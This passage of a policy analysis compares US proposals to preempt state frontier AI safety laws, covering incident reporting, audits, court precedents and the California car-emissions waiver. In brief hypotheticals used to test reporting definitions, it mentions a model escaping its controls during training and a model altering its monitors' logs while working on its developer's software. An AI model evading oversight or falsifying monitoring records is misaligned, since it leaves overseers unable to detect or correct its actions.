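| Thief copies model weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
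| Outside audit | Illinois checks compliance | None | Federal auditors check compliance and whether the safeguards are adequate | Both audits |

A ceiling with federal duties would weaken some state rules and strengthen others. Developers would have longer to report most incidents, but they would have to report stolen weights even if the theft injured nobody. The audit would improve most, because a federal auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

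Bullock adds that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53. He calls xAI's framework under that law bare-bones. But he finds it unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate, so the strongest federal duty might be hard to enforce.

### Federal rules for building, state rules for use

Most proposals to share authority would have Congress regulate how models are developed and leave their use to the states. Representative Erin Houchin, who joined in releasing the June draft, praised it for setting "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This division roughly matches how far a rule's effects reach, since a change in training affects every customer,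 while a filter can apply in one state.

The work is hard to divide because people suffer harm when they use a model, but the cause may lie in how the developer trained it. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that a business using somebody else's model cannot fix a bias in it, because only the developer has the weights and the training data. Filters and age checks can help prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, so ARI goes too far when it claims that developers can do this only by training the models differently. Its argument about evidence is stronger. If a hiring tool rejects too many disabled applicants, the records that would explain why may belong to a developer that the state could no longer regulate.

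Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.

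The savings clause keeps three groups of state laws:

- laws of general applicability and remedies under the common law, which comes from judges' decisions rather than statutes;
- laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including rules on offering and using AI products;
- laws that support the powers the act itself gives to states, such as an attorney general's power to sue over a breach of the federal duties.

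### Five hard cases

The draft would probably preempt a state duty to publish a safety framework. Most of a framework describes how a developer tests its models and decides whether to release them, which counts as development under the draft's definition. Illinois could argue that posting a document is not something a developer does to a model, but its law also makes developers keep the promises in the document, and many of those concern work before release. The draft is less likely to preempt a duty to publish the separate report that accompanies a model's release, because publishing it is an activity "upon" deployment.

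A state incident-reporting rule might apply to some incidents but not others. New York could still require a report if a public chatbot carried out a cyberattack, because that happens after deployment, but not if a model escaped its controls halfway through training.

The Monday example from earlier, in which a model working on its developer's own software altered its monitors' logs, is harder. The draft's definitions for the frontier duties treat a model as deployed once a third party can use it. The preemption section defines deployment separately and requires only that the model be "available for use". A state could argue that a developer deploys a model as soon as its own staff start using it. On that reading, the states would also keep their rules on summaries of internal risk, a result the sponsors probably did not intend.

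State whistleblower protections would probably survive the federal draft. The draft would not affect California's general labor law, which protects employees in any industry who report a violation. SB 53 goes further by protecting safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. This protection applies specifically to AI developers, but it regulates how they treat employees rather than how they build models. A developer could still argue that its purpose is to regulate development. If that argument succeeded, the federal draft would not fill the gap, because it protects only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect.

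A ban on a harmful feature is the most disputed case. Suppose Ohio forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If companies can comply by adding a filter, Ohio is regulating a product that people use, and its law survives. If they can comply only by retraining the model, Bullock expects judges to ask what the law does in practice. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a federal law that barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, reasoning that states could otherwise get around the federal law by regulating sales.

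*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Thousands of companies build chatbots and hiring tools on models that others trained, and the draft would let states regulate those products. Its example is an Idaho chatbot law, which operators can obey with filters, age settings and referrals to crisis services. It also expresses doubt that a law on AI products "specifically" regulates model development just because a company has to change its model to comply.

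Out of Control interprets the Ohio ban more convincingly, because the draft expressly preserves state rules on "offering" AI products and the meat law had no similar clause for sales. Bullock's comparison applies better to the hypothetical testing law from earlier, which would forbid selling a frontier model in California if the developer had trained it without test X. The commerce clause would probably allow that law, for the same reason that it allowed California's pork rule, but the draft could preempt it because it effectively regulates training, even though it is written as a rule on sales.

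A negligence suit over training would almost certainly survive preemption. For example, a teenager's parents might sue a developer for training its model on forums that encourage suicide. The draft preserves common-law remedies, and its phrase "law or regulation" probably would not cover the suit anyway. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The federal boat safety law barred states from enforcing a "law or regulation" on boat equipment that differed from federal rules. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this phrase did not include common-law claims.

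The developer would have one possible defense. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag even though federal law preserved common-law liability. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict against Honda would have removed that choice. If the Commerce Department deliberately allowed several ways to make training safe, a developer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing one of them.

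The exception for laws of general applicability has unclear limits. Bullock notes that experts agree on very little about the phrase, except that it describes a law that does not single out AI. SB 53 plainly fails that test. A statute against deceptive business practices plainly passes, so attorneys general could keep suing AI companies under their states' consumer laws, and might win court orders imposing requirements that their legislatures could no longer enact. It is unclear whether a civil rights act with one new section on algorithms would qualify for the exception.

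### Where the override is wider than the duties

The draft would override state laws on the development of "any" AI model, but its safety duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If California lowered its threshold to cover them, the draft would override the new state rule without replacing it. It would also override, without replacing, the basic state duties of developers that trained a frontier model but had revenue of $50 million or less, because it does not count those companies as frontier developers.

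The draft would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the state rules on development would stop that day. The federal government would have until August 28 to set up a way to report incidents, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks. The framework, incident and audit duties would end with the override on March 1, 2030, unless Congress renewed them. Developers could therefore spend the first of the override's three years with no enforceable duty to publish a framework. A later start date for the override would fix this.

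Bullock thinks the draft's greater harm would come from blocking laws that states have not written yet. He expects AI's dangers to grow, so legislatures may want rules in 2028 that would have seemed extreme in 2026. The draft would stop them from passing any rules on how developers build models. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule displaces only state audit rules.

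### Dividing the work by subject

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft's frontier provisions with the FRONTIER Act, which is close to Bullock's bargain. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, independent auditing, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists state laws that would remain in force, including generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people use AI.

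This makes most of the hard cases easier. Federal law would preempt state framework and incident rules, whether an incident happened in training or afterward. Ohio's chatbot ban would survive as a law protecting minors, and the negligence suit would survive under general law. Whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects, which matters because ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

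The word "new" could protect duties that states had already enacted, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. A court might have to decide which reading the sponsors intended.

In exchange, developers would face stronger federal powers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, with renewals. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This would have given Anthropic a clearer process in June, when the government used export controls against its models.

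The bill would let officials raise the computation threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. This would become a problem over time because, judging by the Claude models, officials would need to lower the threshold more often than raise it.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Federal duties | Effect on state law | Length of the override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
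| Moratorium, 2025 | None for developers | Blocks most AI laws; the Senate version ties this to broadband money | Ten years, later five | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | A national standard, with few details on frontier safety | Overrides laws that impose "undue burdens" | Not specified | Advice to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Overrides laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Discussion draft |
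| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same subjects, plus emergency orders | Overrides state duties in three subjects | No end date in the summary | In House committees |
| Senate draft reported in September 2026 | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Far from a deal in October |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | New regulator, evaluations, power to block dangerous models | Sets a floor | No override of stronger laws | Summary published, bill text to follow |
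| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Leaves stronger laws in place | No override of stronger laws | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Leaves stronger laws in place | No override of stronger laws | Discussion draft |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate draft is reportedly a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described it as a long way from a deal. The entries for the last three proposals draw on Hashim and colleagues, who call the lack of any override of stronger state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

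### From a moratorium to a floor

The shift began before the election. Bullock writes that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a preemption bill, and that Rep. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities in April. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in exchange for preemption. A year later he was offering audits and incident reports, and by July he had also accepted emergency orders and much narrower preemption. Trahan's office says the sponsors narrowed the preemption after criticism from groups including Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit that now backs the bill.

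Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan published the revised plan about two weeks later. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the plan sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. In July she had needed a Republican partner to get a serious hearing, and that partner wanted preemption. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. The timing suggests that the election removed her main reason to trade away state authority, though fear of a catastrophe was also growing in November.

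The election also changed what happens if negotiations fail. Hashim and Irwin reported that before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the last weeks of the old Congress. Bills not passed by January 3, 2027 expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again. If nothing passes, the state frontier laws stay in force, so Democrats who like those laws can wait.

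They still cannot write a federal law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has made preemption a priority, can veto whatever passes. A final bargain could therefore bring back some form of ceiling. The two sides are closer on federal duties than they were in 2025. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also say a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

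### California's second standard for cars

Congress can choose an option between one national rule and fifty state rules. For car exhaust, it allowed exactly two sets of standards. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set emission standards for new vehicles, but it lets California apply for a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress picked California in 1967 by limiting waivers to states that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done.

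The waiver works in three steps:

1. California adopts a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones.
2. The EPA must grant the waiver unless that finding is arbitrary, California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or carmakers would not have enough time and technology to comply.
3. Since 1977, other states with polluted air have been free to adopt California's standard, but only in identical form.

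A frontier AI law could copy this arrangement. If Congress limited the exception to states whose frontier rules were in force on January 1, 2026, California would again be the only one to qualify. New York and Illinois could choose between the federal rules and an exact copy of California's. Because no other state could add its own requirements, a developer would face at most two sets of duties. But Illinois, for example, would lose its audit requirement unless California adopted one.

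It would be harder to show that Californians need a special rule for AI than for car emissions. Los Angeles had unusually bad smog, but a pandemic designed with a frontier model would not stay in California. Congress could instead justify treating California differently on the grounds that many leading developers are based there. Other states might object that this treats them unequally, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument against the car waiver in 2024.

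The waiver has also proved fragile. In December 2024 the EPA approved a California rule that would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and eleven other states had adopted the same rule. Congress canceled the approval the following spring under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate reject recent agency rules by a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that the act did not apply to the waiver. The Senate passed the resolution anyway, 51 to 44, and Trump signed it on June 12, 2025, along with two others on California's truck standards. California and ten other states sued the same day.

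Congress canceled particular waivers granted to California rather than repealing the state's right to apply for them. This was easier because each waiver came from an agency. If a frontier AI law made California's exception depend on the Commerce Department's approval, a later Congress could try to cancel that approval the same way. If the exception were written into the statute itself, opponents would need to pass an ordinary bill to remove it, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.
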